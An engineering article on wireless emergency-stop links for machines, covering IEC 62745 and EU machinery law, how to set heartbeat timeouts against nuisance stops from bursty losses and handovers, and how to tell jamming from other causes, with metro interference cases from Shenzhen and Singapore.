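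The simplest remedy is to leave the setting out and fix an upper limit for the timeout in the base station. Where a machine must run without the radio, a key switch can hand control to a wired station that has its own stop button. It also helps to wire the automatic stop and the operator's stop button to the same output circuit, as IEC notes is done in most systems. Bridging that circuit disables the button too, so the next button test will reveal the problem. If the automatic stop has its own circuit, a bridge across it can go unnoticed for years because the button still works.

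### What IEC 62745 requires

IEC 62745 covers links between an operator's control station and a machine, but not radio links between parts of a machine. Designers have to look elsewhere for the rules on a wireless light curtain, for example. The standard prescribes no protocol or frequency, so they can meet it with many kinds of radio.

The draft divides stops into four functions. A control stop is for ordinary operation. A person triggers a general safe stop or an emergency stop, and every portable or movable remote station must have one or the other. Every safety-related radio system must also have an automatic stop, which needs no human action. Loss of signal must trigger it, and so must other conditions, such as a detected fault in the measures that keep the system's commands from reaching the wrong machine.

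The draft also requires a ready means of silencing the remote station, and it requires a passive stop to follow. Manufacturers can choose among three ways:

- a switch that cuts the power for transmission and whose contacts the operator's hand forces apart, without relying on a spring;
- a battery that comes out without a tool;
- a dedicated function that ends transmission and meets the minimum safety integrity.

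With a heartbeat link, an operator whose stop button is stuck can still stop the machine by removing the transmitter's battery, because the machine stops when it loses the signal. If the link only sends stop commands, removing the battery would leave the operator with no way to stop the machine by radio.

#### Why the radio button cannot be the only one

Under a note in the draft, which refers to IEC 60204-1, an emergency stop device on a radio unit may not be the only way to trigger a machine's emergency stop. Peter Still, a member of the IEC 60204-1 maintenance team, explained the reasoning in Hoist Magazine. He objected that radio units are portable and run on batteries, though he did not dispute the reliability of the better ones.

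A heartbeat solves part of this problem by stopping the machine if the battery fails or the operator walks out of range, so nobody is left beside a running machine with a dead button. Most of Still's case, which he made knowing about this automatic stop, concerns people other than the operator. A bystander who sees an accident coming may not know where the operator is. A radio unit lying on a bench may be switched off or belong to another machine, and a stranger who tries its button loses seconds that a fixed red button would have saved. When a machine is running under wired control, the idle radio unit sends no heartbeat, and the machine doesn't need one to keep running.

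He adds that a person who resets a fixed button by releasing it stands where it was pressed and can see whether the danger has passed. A portable unit may have been anywhere when the machine stopped, so the person resetting it may not be able to see the danger.

Still was writing about an earlier edition of IEC 60204-1, which did not let manufacturers label the stop button on a radio unit as an emergency stop. The draft of IEC 62745 provides for an emergency stop on the remote station, but a second device is needed as before. This affects machines such as small mobile robots, whose designers might want to leave the button off the body to save space.

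#### The status of the draft

The vote on the draft closed on 20 February 2026. The European catalogue still lists it as unpublished, with a publication date of 20 June 2027. In July 2026, IEC's catalogue listed only the first edition, from March 2017. The draft carries a notice that it may change and should not be used for reference.

Until the second edition appears, a purchaser can ask only for conformity with the first. IEC's first edition, from 2017, has clauses on data transfer, on ending the remote station's transmission and on stop functions, under nearly the same headings as the second. It has no clause on cybersecurity, so a declaration of conformity with it is little evidence of protection against forged or replayed frames. A purchaser worried about such frames should put protection against them in the contract.

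### Why noise does not pass for a heartbeat

A receiver that picks up only noise may still turn it into bits. If random bits could restart the timer, a jammer might keep the machine running by accident. If a frame has a 32-bit address and a 32-bit error-detection code, a random string of bits has a chance of 1 in 2⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, of matching both. A receiver that tested 10,000 such strings every second would accept one about every 58 million years, and this would keep the machine running for only one more timeout.

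A damaged frame is more likely to be accepted, because most of its bits, including the address, are still correct. A few flipped bits could change "pressed" to "released" without the error-detection code catching it. IEC's draft limits this risk in two steps.

The first limit applies to each frame. The designer must show that the chance of accepting a wrong frame is below 10⁻⁸, assuming that interference flips one bit in a thousand unless there is proof of a better channel. The designer can instead make any two permitted frames differ in at least four bit positions, or in a twentieth of the frame's bits if that is more. With a difference of four, three flipped bits cannot turn one permitted frame into another.

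For safety functions the draft adds a limit per hour:

Λ = *R* × *ν* × *b*

*R* is the chance that a frame contains an error the receiver misses, *ν* is the largest number of safety-related frames per hour, and *b* is the largest number of base stations listening. Λ, the hourly rate of undetected errors, must stay below 1% of the dangerous failure rate allowed for the safety function, which leaves the other 99% for relays, processors and everything else.

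Take a remote station that sends ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, to one base station. Let the permitted rate of dangerous failures be 10⁻⁶ per hour, the ceiling for SIL 2 and PL d. Then Λ must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour, and

*R* < 10⁻⁸ / (36,000 × 1) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹³

This is about one missed error in 3.6 trillion frames, which is 36,000 times stricter than the per-frame limit. Under constant interference, a link that only just met the per-frame limit would let a wrong frame through about every 2,800 hours.

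The hourly limit can decide which code a designer uses. A common approximation for *R* takes the chance that enough bits flip to turn one permitted frame into another, and divides it by the number of possible code values. For a 128-bit frame with a 16-bit code that catches up to three flipped bits, *R* is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The code meets the limit of 10⁻⁸ per frame but misses the hourly limit by a factor of about 500. A 32-bit code that catches up to five flipped bits lowers *R* to about 10⁻¹⁸, well within both limits.

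Sending frames more often or to more receivers tightens the requirement on *R*. If the same remote station sends a frame every 10 ms instead of every 100 ms, *R* has to be ten times smaller. If a safety controller sends its heartbeat to thirty warehouse trucks, *R* has to be thirty times smaller than for one truck, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵. A 32-bit code of this kind still meets the requirement with both changes together.

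The formula is somewhat conservative for a stop function because it counts every undetected error as a dangerous failure. Most wrong frames would do no harm, and one that hid a button press would usually delay the stop only until the next frame arrived. But the formula covers only chance errors, not forged frames.

### What European law requires when the link fails

European law on this point is about to change from prescribing a method to prescribing a result. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), which still applies, requires the second of the two designs for every machine with wireless control. Under it, "an automatic stop must be activated when correct control signals are not received", expressly including when communication is lost.

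The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the new Machinery Regulation, replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027. Its sentence on wireless control states that a failed or faulty connection "shall not lead to a hazardous situation", but no longer includes the automatic stop. This will change little for a crane or a conveyor, since stopping is the obvious way to comply. Makers of machines that are dangerous when they stop abruptly, such as walking robots, will have more freedom, but they will have to show that whatever the machine does instead is safe.

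The Regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically and immediately if they detect no validation signal within a specified time. This is a heartbeat with a timeout, though the Regulation lets the manufacturer choose the length of the timeout. The machines must also stop if the driver loses control, if they receive a stop signal, or if they detect a fault in a safety-related part.

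A different rule covers machines that drive themselves. A person may supervise them remotely without watching all the time, but they must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. The rule does not specify whether a dropped connection makes the function inactive, or after how many seconds. A manufacturer could read it as requiring a heartbeat from the control room, or as allowing short gaps because supervision need not be continuous.

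The same section allows the supervisor to start, stop or move the machine remotely only when he or she can see its working area, directly or through a camera. Taken literally, this would prevent a supervisor whose camera feed has failed from sending a stop. This is very unlikely to be the intention, because under the Regulation's general rules nothing may impede stopping. A designer should apply the condition only to starting and moving, and leave the stop available at all times.

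The Regulation also extends the Directive's section on supply failures, which deals only with power, to cover interruption, return and fluctuation of the network connection. It adds a requirement that control systems withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the circumstances and risks call for it. A manufacturer who relies on a radio stop will find it hard to argue that jamming is unforeseeable, so jamming belongs in the risk assessment.

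The new rules have gaps in their coverage and timing. The Regulation excludes tractors covered by the EU's separate tractor law, but not machinery mounted on them, so a driverless tractor may not have to meet the Regulation's rule on validation signals. Dealers can keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the Directive before the changeover. If the second edition of IEC 62745 is published on schedule, it will appear five months after the Regulation takes effect, so the first manufacturers to comply will have to do so without it.

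*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation in July, mainly so that requirements for high-risk AI systems can be added by August 2028. The amending articles, reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, do not change the sentence on wireless control or the January date.

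## Setting the heartbeat interval and the timeout

The Machinery Regulation requires a remote-controlled machine to stop when no validation signal arrives within a specified time, but manufacturers have to choose that time themselves. A short timeout stops the machine soon after the operator loses control of it. But every radio link occasionally drops a frame, and a machine that stopped at the first missing frame would hardly get any work done. A longer timeout keeps the machine running through these gaps, but it also lets the machine travel further without a working stop button.

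The designer chooses the timeout and the heartbeat interval, which is the time between frames. Dividing the timeout by the interval gives *N*, the number of frames in a row that must go missing before the machine stops. For example, a warehouse vehicle that drives at 2 m/s and expects a frame every 100 ms has a timeout of 300 ms if *N* = 3. In practice the timeout has to be a little longer, or a third frame that arrives a few milliseconds late would count as missing. The figures below ignore this margin.

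### The time budget

The distance the vehicle travels after somebody presses the button is

*d* = *v* × *t* + braking distance

where *v* is the speed and *t* is the time until the brakes come on. That time consists of detection, transmission and processing. If the link works, detection takes at most one interval, because the next frame carries the news of the press. If the link is down, it can take the whole timeout. Suppose that transmission and processing together take 50 ms, and that the brakes slow the vehicle by 2 m/s every second, which gives a braking distance of 1 m.

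| | Link works | Link down, *N* = 3 | Link down, *N* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100 ms, 0.2 m | 300 ms, 0.6 m | 500 ms, 1.0 m |
| Transmission and processing | 50 ms, 0.1 m | 50 ms, 0.1 m | 50 ms, 0.1 m |
| Braking | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Total, at worst | 1.3 m | 1.7 m | 2.1 m |

PROFIsafe, the safety protocol for industrial networks that Ding and colleagues used, has a standard method for calculating the delay before the brakes engage. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) divides the path into five parts: the input device that reads the button, a transmission, the safety controller, another transmission, and the output device that acts on the machine. The designer adds up the longest normal delay of each part. If a part fails just as somebody presses the button, the stop has to wait for that part's watchdog, so the designer also adds the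 largest difference between any part's watchdog time and its longest normal delay. For example, if the five delays add up to 100 ms and the largest difference is 40 ms, the response time is 140 ms. The method allows for only one failure at a time.

In *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time*, Beuster, Doebbert and colleagues (2024) timed an emergency stop in a test cell with conveyor belts and robots. The stop signal reached the controller over a private 5G network and IO-Link Wireless, a factory radio protocol. It took 66.8 ms on average, and at most 113.5 ms, to get from the button to the controller and back to the robot. Adding up the longest delay in each segment gave 149.6 ms, which the researchers converted into a safety distance of 0.3 m for a hand moving at 2 m/s. This distance is valid only while the link works, because the sum includes no timeout. The sum also leaves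 out the time the robot needs to come to rest.

### How often ordinary losses stop the machine

Let *p* now stand for the probability that a frame goes missing, and assume for the moment that each loss is independent of the others. A nuisance stop needs one frame that arrives followed by *N* that do not, and the chance of this sequence is (1 − *p*) × *p*^*N*. With *f* frames an hour, the rate of nuisance stops is about

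*f* × (1 − *p*) × *p*^*N*

The example vehicle expects 36,000 frames an hour. If 1% of them go missing, the formula gives these results:

| *N* | Distance before braking | Nuisance stops, one vehicle | Nuisance stops, fleet of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 m | 356 an hour | 17,800 an hour |
| 2 | 0.4 m | 3.6 an hour | 178 an hour |
| 3 | 0.6 m | 0.036 an hour, or one in 28 hours | 1.8 an hour |
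| 4 | 0.8 m | one in 2,800 hours | one in 56 hours |
| 5 | 1.0 m | one in 280,000 hours | one in 5,600 hours |

Each frame added to the timeout lets the vehicle travel another 20 cm before it stops and makes nuisance stops a hundred times rarer. A stop every 28 hours may be tolerable for a single vehicle, but a fleet of 50 would have one roughly every half hour, so a setting that worked well in a trial with one vehicle can cause too many stops in the full fleet.

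The result is also very sensitive to *p*. If the loss rate doubles to 2%, a vehicle with *N* = 3 stops eight times as often, about once every three and a half hours. At 10% it would stop 32 times an hour.

If the remote station sends a frame every 50 ms and the timeout stays at 300 ms, a nuisance stop requires six lost frames in a row. The formula treats these losses as independent and gives one nuisance stop in 14 million hours, with no increase in stopping distance. But two frames sent 50 ms apart usually pass through the same radio conditions, so if one is lost, the other probably will be too. This is a bigger problem than the side effects of the extra frames, which drain the battery faster, take up more of the channel and tighten the limit on undetected errors.

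Under complete jamming, no frame arrives, so *N* misses in a row are certain, and *N* only affects how far the vehicle travels before it stops. The rate formula gives zero at *p* = 1 because it measures how often runs of losses begin, and complete jamming causes a single run that lasts until the jammer stops. A weaker jammer that blocks only some frames raises *p*.

### Losses that come in bursts

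In practice, lost frames tend to cluster, for example when a truck parks in front of an antenna or a neighbouring network gets busy. If an outage lasts 400 ms, at least 400 ms pass between the last frame before it and the first frame after it. A 300 ms timer therefore runs out every time, however low the average loss rate is and however often frames are sent. With *N* = 5, the vehicle just avoids stopping.

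Cuozzo, Testi and colleagues point out in *Research Directions and Modeling Guidelines for Industrial Internet of Things Applications* (2024) that the usual measure of a radio link's reliability, the percentage of packets delivered on time, does not reflect how the losses are distributed. Industrial users therefore also specify a survival time, the longest an application can go without an expected message. For a heartbeat link, this is in effect the timeout.

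Engineers commonly describe bursts with the Gilbert–Elliott model, in which the link switches between a good and a bad state. In its simplest form every frame arrives in the good state and none in the bad one. Let *g* be the chance, at each frame, of switching from good to bad, and *r* the chance of switching back. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026), which uses the model to imitate poor mobile connections, gives the two resulting quantities:

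average loss rate *L* = *g* / (*g* + *r*)

average burst length *B* = 1 / *r*

The rate of nuisance stops follows from these. A share *L* of all frames falls in the bad state, and each of those frames has a chance *r* of being the last of its burst, so *f* × *L* × *r* bursts end every hour, and as many begin. A burst reaches *N* frames with probability (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1). The rate is therefore

*f* × *L* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1)

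Suppose the example vehicle still misses 1% of its frames, but in bursts that average four frames, or 400 ms. Then *r* is 0.25 and there are 90 bursts an hour. With *N* = 3, about 51 of them are long enough to stop the vehicle, roughly 1,400 times the rate for independent losses. Raising *N* to 5 only reduces this to 28 stops an hour. To return to roughly one stop in 28 hours, the vehicle would need *N* = 28, which means a timeout of 2.8 seconds and 5.6 m of travel before braking.

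#### What measured links do

Bursts of this length do occur. For *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity*, Nielsen, Leyva-Mayorga and Popovski (2019) sent a small packet every 100 ms over LTE (the fourth-generation mobile network) and Wi-Fi for several working days on a Danish campus. Every packet eventually arrived because both systems repeat failed transmissions, but some were late. The researchers counted packets delayed beyond a set limit as lost and fitted the two-state model to the result. Their limit corresponds to the maximum age at which a base station still accepts a frame. The table applies their fitted values to the example vehicle.

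| Link and maximum age | Share of frames too late | Average burst | Bursts long enough to stop the vehicle, *N* = 3 | The same, *N* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi, 38 ms | 5.2% | 1.1 frames | 5 an hour | one in 71 hours |
| LTE, 38 ms | 6.5% | 3.9 frames | 330 an hour | 180 an hour |
| LTE, 42 ms | 0.5% | 1.1 frames | 1.7 an hour | one in 57 hours |

At 38 ms the two links have similar loss rates, and the formula for independent losses predicts 5 stops an hour on Wi-Fi and 9 on LTE. This is about right for Wi-Fi but far too low for LTE, where late packets tended to follow one another. On LTE, 90% of packets arrived within about 36 ms and 99% within about 40 ms, so with a 38 ms limit, a millisecond or two decided whether a packet in the slowest tenth counted as late. Raising the limit by 4 ms removes nearly all the stops and adds 8 mm to the vehicle's travel. A designer who sets an age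 limit without first measuring the delays could easily set it a few milliseconds too low and cause many more stops.

The researchers also simulated sending every packet over both networks at once. A frame then counts as missing only if both copies are late. For the example vehicle with *N* = 3 and the 38 ms limit, their values give one stop about every five and a half hours. This assumes that the two networks fail independently, which would not be true if a steel door closed between the vehicle and both antennas. Nielsen and colleagues call their results indicative because the results come from a single place.

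Where the losses happen also matters. In *Integration of 5G and Industrial Digital Models*, Cañete-Martín, Gómez-Jerez and colleagues (2024) simulated a plant that presses car doors, with two automated vehicles bringing steel sheets from a warehouse. One vehicle sent its position to the second every second over 5G, and the receiving vehicle stopped after three missed messages. They tried two positions for the base station and two ways of coding the signal, one more robust than the other.

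| Base station and coding | Messages missed | Average time between stops | Share of time stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A, sturdier | 10.5% | 25 minutes | 1.2% |
| Position A, faster | 20.6% | 5 minutes | 12.2% |
| Position B, sturdier | 4.1% | 200 minutes | 0.1% |
| Position B, faster | 9.8% | 15 minutes | 2.7% |

With the faster coding and the base station at position B, the vehicle missed slightly fewer messages than with the sturdier coding and the base station at position A, but it stopped more often and stood still for about twice as long. The loss rate also rose with distance from the base station, so the losses were probably concentrated on different parts of the route in the two setups. Moving the base station from A to B, closer to where the vehicles spent most of their time, reduced the stops under either coding. Every run used a three-second timeout, so the comparison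 did not test the safer distance that a shorter timeout would have given, but it does show how much a designer can reduce stops before changing the timeout.

A weakness of the two-state model is that it makes long bursts very rare, because each additional frame in a burst multiplies the probability by the same factor. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (2026), a study of remote surgery, uses four states and a distribution in which very long bursts are more common. The two-state model is also easy to misconfigure. In *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, the network emulator treated the user's loss rate as *g*, so a setting of 1% produced an average loss of 2.8%. Earlier versions left out *r* and generated independent losses, which make a timeout look much better than it is.

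### Changing access points

The longest routine gaps come when a moving device switches from one access point or base station to the next. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* reports that bursts on mobile networks can last hundreds of milliseconds during a handover, deep fading or congestion. *Roaming Performance Analysis and Comparison between Wi-Fi and Private Cellular Network* (2023) reports gaps of 1 to 16 seconds when phones and similar devices moved from Wi-Fi to a private mobile network. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), researchers drove a loop while streaming camera pictures over public 5G. The delay at times rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds, in some cases for more than 30 seconds, and spikes tended to coincide with handovers. A heartbeat of a few dozen bytes uses far less of the connection than video, so a stop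 link on the same network would probably do better, but a timeout of a few hundred milliseconds would still stop the machine during such a drive.

In 2024, Beuster and colleagues presented a roaming emergency stop designed for this problem. Each automation cell has its own radio master, and the portable switch must leave one master before it can join the next. The link uses IO-Link Wireless with a safety layer on top. Each safety frame contains error-detection and authentication codes. It also contains a counter and its radio slot number, so a cell can reject frames that are out of sequence or meant for another cell.

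The researchers tested the switch-over on a bench, using cables instead of antennas. They connected one device to two masters through an adjustable attenuator, which weakens the signal as distance would, and recorded 300 handovers at each setting. In a preliminary test, they cut the device off from a single master and timed its reconnection.

With a strong signal, a safe reconnection took 0.475 seconds on average and at most 0.512. The safety layer accounted for about 25 ms of that. Near the limit of reception, the average rose to 2.9 seconds and the maximum to 5.9. A handover between two masters took about 100 ms longer than a simple reconnection, because the device had to close the old connection first and the masters shared the channels on which devices sign on. At the weakest signal the researchers consider usable, 99% of handovers finished within 0.95 seconds. A few handovers under moderate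 conditions took up to about 2.6 seconds.

For the example vehicle, even the shortest of these gaps spans four or five heartbeats. With *N* = 3 the vehicle would stop at every cell boundary, and with *N* = 5 it would stop at most of them. A timeout of one second would cover 99% of handovers, but the vehicle would travel 2 m before braking. If it crossed ten boundaries an hour, the remaining 1% would stop it about once every ten hours.

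Within a cell, the same radio completes a cycle every 5 ms. The handover alone would force the designer to set a timeout many times longer than the rest of the journey requires. The researchers suggest either scheduling the handover for when the device is in a safe area, or giving the device two radios so that it can join the new cell before it leaves the old one. For production lines that workers rearrange only occasionally, the researchers propose letting the connection drop and checking the emergency stop before putting it back into service. These figures come from a shielded set-up, so gaps may be longer in a hall full of moving metal.

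### Watchdog times in practice

Hand-held control panels, whose operators may have a hand near the moving parts, have the tightest timing requirements. In 2018, *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* gave a watchdog timeout of under 30 ms for these panels, with a frame every 4 to 8 ms, and some applications needed a timeout below 10 ms. A part moving at 2 m/s travels 6 cm in 30 ms. The paper proposed redesigning Wi-Fi to meet these requirements. In their 2024 overview, Cuozzo and colleagues still list an interval of 8 ms and a survival time of 16 ms for an emergency stop on such a panel. The same row of their table gives a required mean time between link failures of only about one day, so even this demanding specification accepts about one nuisance stop a day.

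Recent measurements show how far general-purpose wireless networks are from these values. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, ran safety messages between a gateway and a controller over Ethernet, Wi-Fi 6 and a private 5G network, with several levels of protection against tampering. These are their results with the safety layer switched on:

| Network | Average delay | Longest delay |
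|---|---|---|
| Ethernet | about 4 ms | 8 to 10 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5 to 6 ms | 73 to 90 ms |
| Private 5G | 27 to 31 ms | 52 to 61 ms |

A 30 ms watchdog would work on the cable but would trip almost continually on 5G, where the average message takes about 30 ms. Much of the 5G delay comes from the safety protocol, which waits for a reply to every request, so the delay includes travel in both directions. Without the protocol, the average was 15 ms.

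Wi-Fi is much faster than 5G on average, but the timeout has to cover the slowest message, and 5G's slowest messages arrive sooner. The difference comes from how devices take turns transmitting. *Towards Future Industrial Connectivity* (Arendt, Böcker et al., 2025) explains that a Wi-Fi device listens until the channel is free, waits a random time and then transmits. If two devices transmit at once, each picks its next waiting time from a range twice as long, so delays grow quickly on a busy channel. In a 5G network, the base station assigns the turns. A device has to request one first, which slows every message, but the wait is predictable.

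Beuster and colleagues conclude that 5G allows a tighter watchdog, and their figures support this for the conditions they tested. However, they based each maximum on 10,000 cycles, which take little more than eight minutes at their sensor's 50 ms cycle. If none of 10,000 messages exceeds a limit, the usual statistical rule of thumb is that the true share of late messages could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or up to eleven an hour at ten messages a second. A plant that wants no more than one nuisance stop a month needs weeks of measurements before it can trust a maximum. Percentiles are even less useful for this purpose. 5G-ACIA (2025), an industry association for 5G in factories, reported that 95% of messages in a test of the industrial network PROFINET over 5G arrived within 52.6 ms, against 45.1 ms by wire. A watchdog set to 52.6 ms on that 5G link would trip on one message in twenty.

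Protection against tampering hardly affected the delays, but it made the frames longer. On the IO-Link Wireless part of the set-up, one radio track could serve eight devices without the safety layer, four with it, and two when the frames also carried an authentication code. A designer who needs more devices on the track may have to lengthen the heartbeat interval.

#### How PROFIsafe users set the watchdog

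In PROFIsafe, the engineer enters the watchdog time in milliseconds, and only a message with the next sequence number restarts the watchdog. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International permits wireless links only if they are available enough to avoid nuisance trips.

The watchdog time must be longer than the normal worst case, which is the sum of the transmission delays and the response times of the device and the controller. The specification strongly recommends exceeding this sum by no more than 30%. *Why Should the Watchdog Time (F_WD_Time) Not Be More Than 130%* (PS-cE, 2024), a post by an expert on the PROFINET forum, explains that the standard formula for the response time assumes a watchdog time within that limit. Adding 30% to the longest delays that Beuster and colleagues measured in 2026 gives about 80 ms for 5G and 116 ms for Wi-Fi. A machine moving at 2 m/s travels about 16 cm and 23 cm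 in those times.

The underlying network also has its own timer. Siemens' *Areas of Operation for Industrial Wireless LAN in a PROFINET IO Environment* (2023) states that, by default, three consecutive lost packets cause a bus error, the same *N* = 3 as in the example. For devices that move between access points, Siemens gives a minimum interval of 128 ms for up to four devices on standard Wi-Fi, and 32 ms for up to sixteen with its own extension, in which the access point polls each device in turn. Three misses therefore take 384 ms on standard Wi-Fi, during which the vehicle travels 77 cm, or 96 ms with the extension, during which it travels 19 cm.

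The timeout can be much longer where other equipment protects people. Arendt and colleagues studied five automated vehicles that carry parts through a working Miele washing-machine factory. Each vehicle sends a heartbeat to the central software and stops if the reply takes more than one second. At 2 m/s a vehicle would travel 2 m in that time, but on-board sensors stop it for obstacles regardless of the network. The researchers loaded the factory's Wi-Fi 6 and a temporary 5G network with traffic from sixteen test units. On 5G the round trip stayed below 50 ms, a twentieth of the limit, even at 90% load. On Wi-Fi it was usually below 5 ms at light load but averaged more than 100 ms at high load. Only 0.3% of the Wi-Fi packets never arrived, because the network kept resending failed transmissions, which turned most losses into delays.

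#### A request for ten seconds

People who have to keep machines running often want long timeouts. In *PROFISAFE Time disconnection*, an engineer posting as Tristan_Brest (2025) asked the PROFINET forum how to keep a machine running through gaps of up to ten seconds in the link to its remote emergency stop. His equipment would not accept a timeout longer than 1.92 seconds. The forum's expert replied that this limit was probably specific to his device, because the protocol allows up to 65,535 ms, or just over a minute. He warned that somebody might press the button during a gap and nothing would happen for ten seconds, and advised asking a safety manager whether that was acceptable.

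At 2 m/s, the example vehicle would travel 20 m during a ten-second gap. A designer can allow longer gaps by lowering the speed. At 1 m/s, the vehicle travels 0.6 m during a 600 ms timeout, the same distance as during a 300 ms timeout at 2 m/s, and its braking distance falls from 1 m to 25 cm. The base station could lengthen the timeout automatically when the vehicle slows down, if its speed reading is reliable enough for a safety function. But to stay within 0.6 m during a ten-second gap, the vehicle could move no faster than 6 cm/s, so an engineer with gaps of that length needs a better link.

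## Assessing how jamming affects the link and what resists it

When somebody jams a heartbeat link, the machine stops within about one timeout, but it loses working time with every such stop. Designers therefore also want the link to withstand as much unwanted radio power as possible.

### Wanted and unwanted power

A radio transmits bits as changes in a wave, for example a slightly higher frequency for a one and a slightly lower frequency for a zero. The receiver picks up the sum of all the waves in its channel and reads each bit according to which of the two frequencies the sum resembles more. As the power of the unwanted signals approaches that of the wanted signal, the receiver gets more bits wrong. The error-detection code then no longer matches the received bits, and the base station discards the frame.

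Engineers describe the situation with the jamming-to-signal ratio, *J*/*S*, which is the unwanted power at the receiver divided by the wanted power. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so

*J*/*S* = (*P*ⱼ × *G*ⱼ) / (*P*ₛ × *G*ₛ) × (*D*ₛ / *D*ⱼ)²

The letter s marks the remote station and j marks the source of the unwanted power. *P* is the transmitted power and *D* is the distance to the base station. *G* is the combined gain of the antennas at both ends of the path, where gain measures how strongly an antenna favours a direction. The formula assumes all the unwanted power falls within the receiver's channel.

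A designer has little control over the unwanted source but can improve the wanted signal. Halving the distance between the operator and the base station, for example by moving the station's antenna from the end of a hall to the middle, cuts *J*/*S* to a quarter. Quadrupling the transmitter power would have the same effect, but it would drain the battery faster and might exceed the legal limit.

The table shows how much this can matter. Its figures come from the textbook formula for the share of wrong bits, ½ × e^(−*S*/2*J*), in a simple receiver that distinguishes two frequencies in noise. The frames are 128 bits long, and the unwanted power stays constant while the operator moves.

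| Operator's distance from the base station | *J*/*S* | Wrong bits | Frames lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.02 | fewer than 1 in 100 billion | practically none |
| 20 m | 0.08 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 25 m | 0.125 | 0.9% | 69% |
| 40 m | 0.32 | 10% | practically all |

At 20 m, the nuisance-rate formula gives about 50 stops an hour for the example vehicle with *N* = 3. At 40 m the link fails completely, although the unwanted power is only a third of the wanted power. Receivers that can correct errors tolerate a higher ratio of unwanted to wanted power, but they too go from working well to failing over a short distance. On a two-way link, the ratio must also be low enough at the remote station, which may be much closer to the source of the interference than the machine is.

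### Telling jamming from other causes

The timer treats all missing frames alike, but whoever restarts the machine needs to know whether to charge a battery, move a Wi-Fi access point or look for an attacker. *A Novel Jamming Attacks Detection Approach Based on Machine Learning* (2020) lists four readings that ordinary network hardware can supply: the share of received packets with errors, the share of packets delivered, the received signal strength, and whether the channel is clear. The share delivered is easy to calculate with a heartbeat, because the base station knows how many frames it should have received.

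Continuous jamming keeps the power in the channel high without pauses. Ordinary devices transmit in turns, so their interference alternates between busy and idle. *Jam-X* (2012), a method in which sensors use a deliberate jamming signal to communicate with each other, relies on this difference. The receiver measures the power many times in quick succession, and a single reading at the background level rules out a continuous signal. The test works only if the series of measurements lasts longer than the longest busy period of the other devices.

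A reactive jammer transmits only when it senses traffic, so the channel looks normal between frames, but the frames arrive damaged. According to *Efficiency and detectability of random reactive jamming in carrier sense wireless networks* (2018), reactive jamming is generally harder to detect than constant jamming. Packets can also collide without a jammer when two devices are within range of the same access point but can't hear each other, so neither waits for the other to finish. The access point can't always distinguish these collisions from an attack.

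| Cause | Power in the channel | Frames at the base station |
|---|---|---|
| Flat battery or remote station out of range | Low | None, or a few weak ones |
| Continuous jamming | High without pauses | Few or none pass the checks |
| Reactive jamming | High only while a frame is in the air | Many fail the error check |
| Accidental interference | Rises and falls with other devices' traffic | Some get through in the pauses |

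These patterns can overlap. For example, a source that sweeps across a wide band looks like a series of pulses to a receiver tuned to one channel.

### Interference that stopped trains

Some metro systems control their trains by radio, and the trains brake when they lose contact with trackside equipment. On 1 November 2012, trains on the Shekou line in Shenzhen, China, repeatedly stalled or ran below full speed between 8:15 and 9:30 a.m. Huang and Shi (2012), in *Metro disruption leads to calls to ban Wi-Fi on train*, report that the operator suspected passengers' portable Wi-Fi routers but had reached no final conclusion five days later.

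The suspicion was plausible because almost every metro in mainland China ran its train radio at 2.4 GHz, the band that consumer devices use, as Chen and He explain in *Shenzhen Metro shuts off 3G service for a day*. The routers got their internet connection from the 3G mobile network, so the operator tested the theory by having 3G service switched off on two lines for 24 hours. Interference Technology, a trade publication, reported that the company believed the routers had triggered the emergency brakes. But Shanghai's main operator told Huang and Shi that it used the same type of train control on six lines and had never had signal interference. The Shenzhen case was therefore probably accidental interference, though there is no published proof of the cause.

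A case in Singapore four years later is better established. Trains on the Circle Line lost signalling communication about 200 times between 28 August and 2 September 2016. Coconuts' *A train with faulty signalling hardware* quotes the transport authority, which found that one train, PV46, was very likely responsible. Its faulty hardware sent erroneous signals that kept nearby trains from communicating with the track, which triggered their emergency brakes. *Written reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* later confirmed that a hardware malfunction on one train had caused the problem.

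The incidents had seemed random because they occurred at different places along the line. GovTech's *Rogue Train along the Circle Line MRT* describes how government data scientists plotted each one by time and location and found that some of the points fell on a straight line. Such a line represents something moving along the track at a steady speed. The moving source was PV46, a train in the railway's own fleet, so keeping passengers' devices out of the band would not have prevented these stops. A mine or warehouse can make the same kind of chart if its machines record when and where they lose the signal.

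### Analyses and tests of emergency stop links

Doebbert and colleagues rated jamming as a threat only to availability in their 2022 security analysis of IO-Link Wireless. If a jammer covers all the frequencies a device uses, valid packets no longer arrive in time and the master, the protocol's base station, returns to its initial safe mode. The researchers consider attacks over the radio fairly unlikely because the attacker has to be physically close. They expect attackers to prefer devices they can reach over a network.

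This analysis was theoretical, and the protocol's safety layer was still a proposal. The group's 2024 tests of IO-Link Wireless, covered above, measured response times and handovers without a jammer. In the most relevant later experiment, two US government institutes, NIOSH (occupational safety) and NIST (measurement), tested a commercial emergency stop against Wi-Fi interference.

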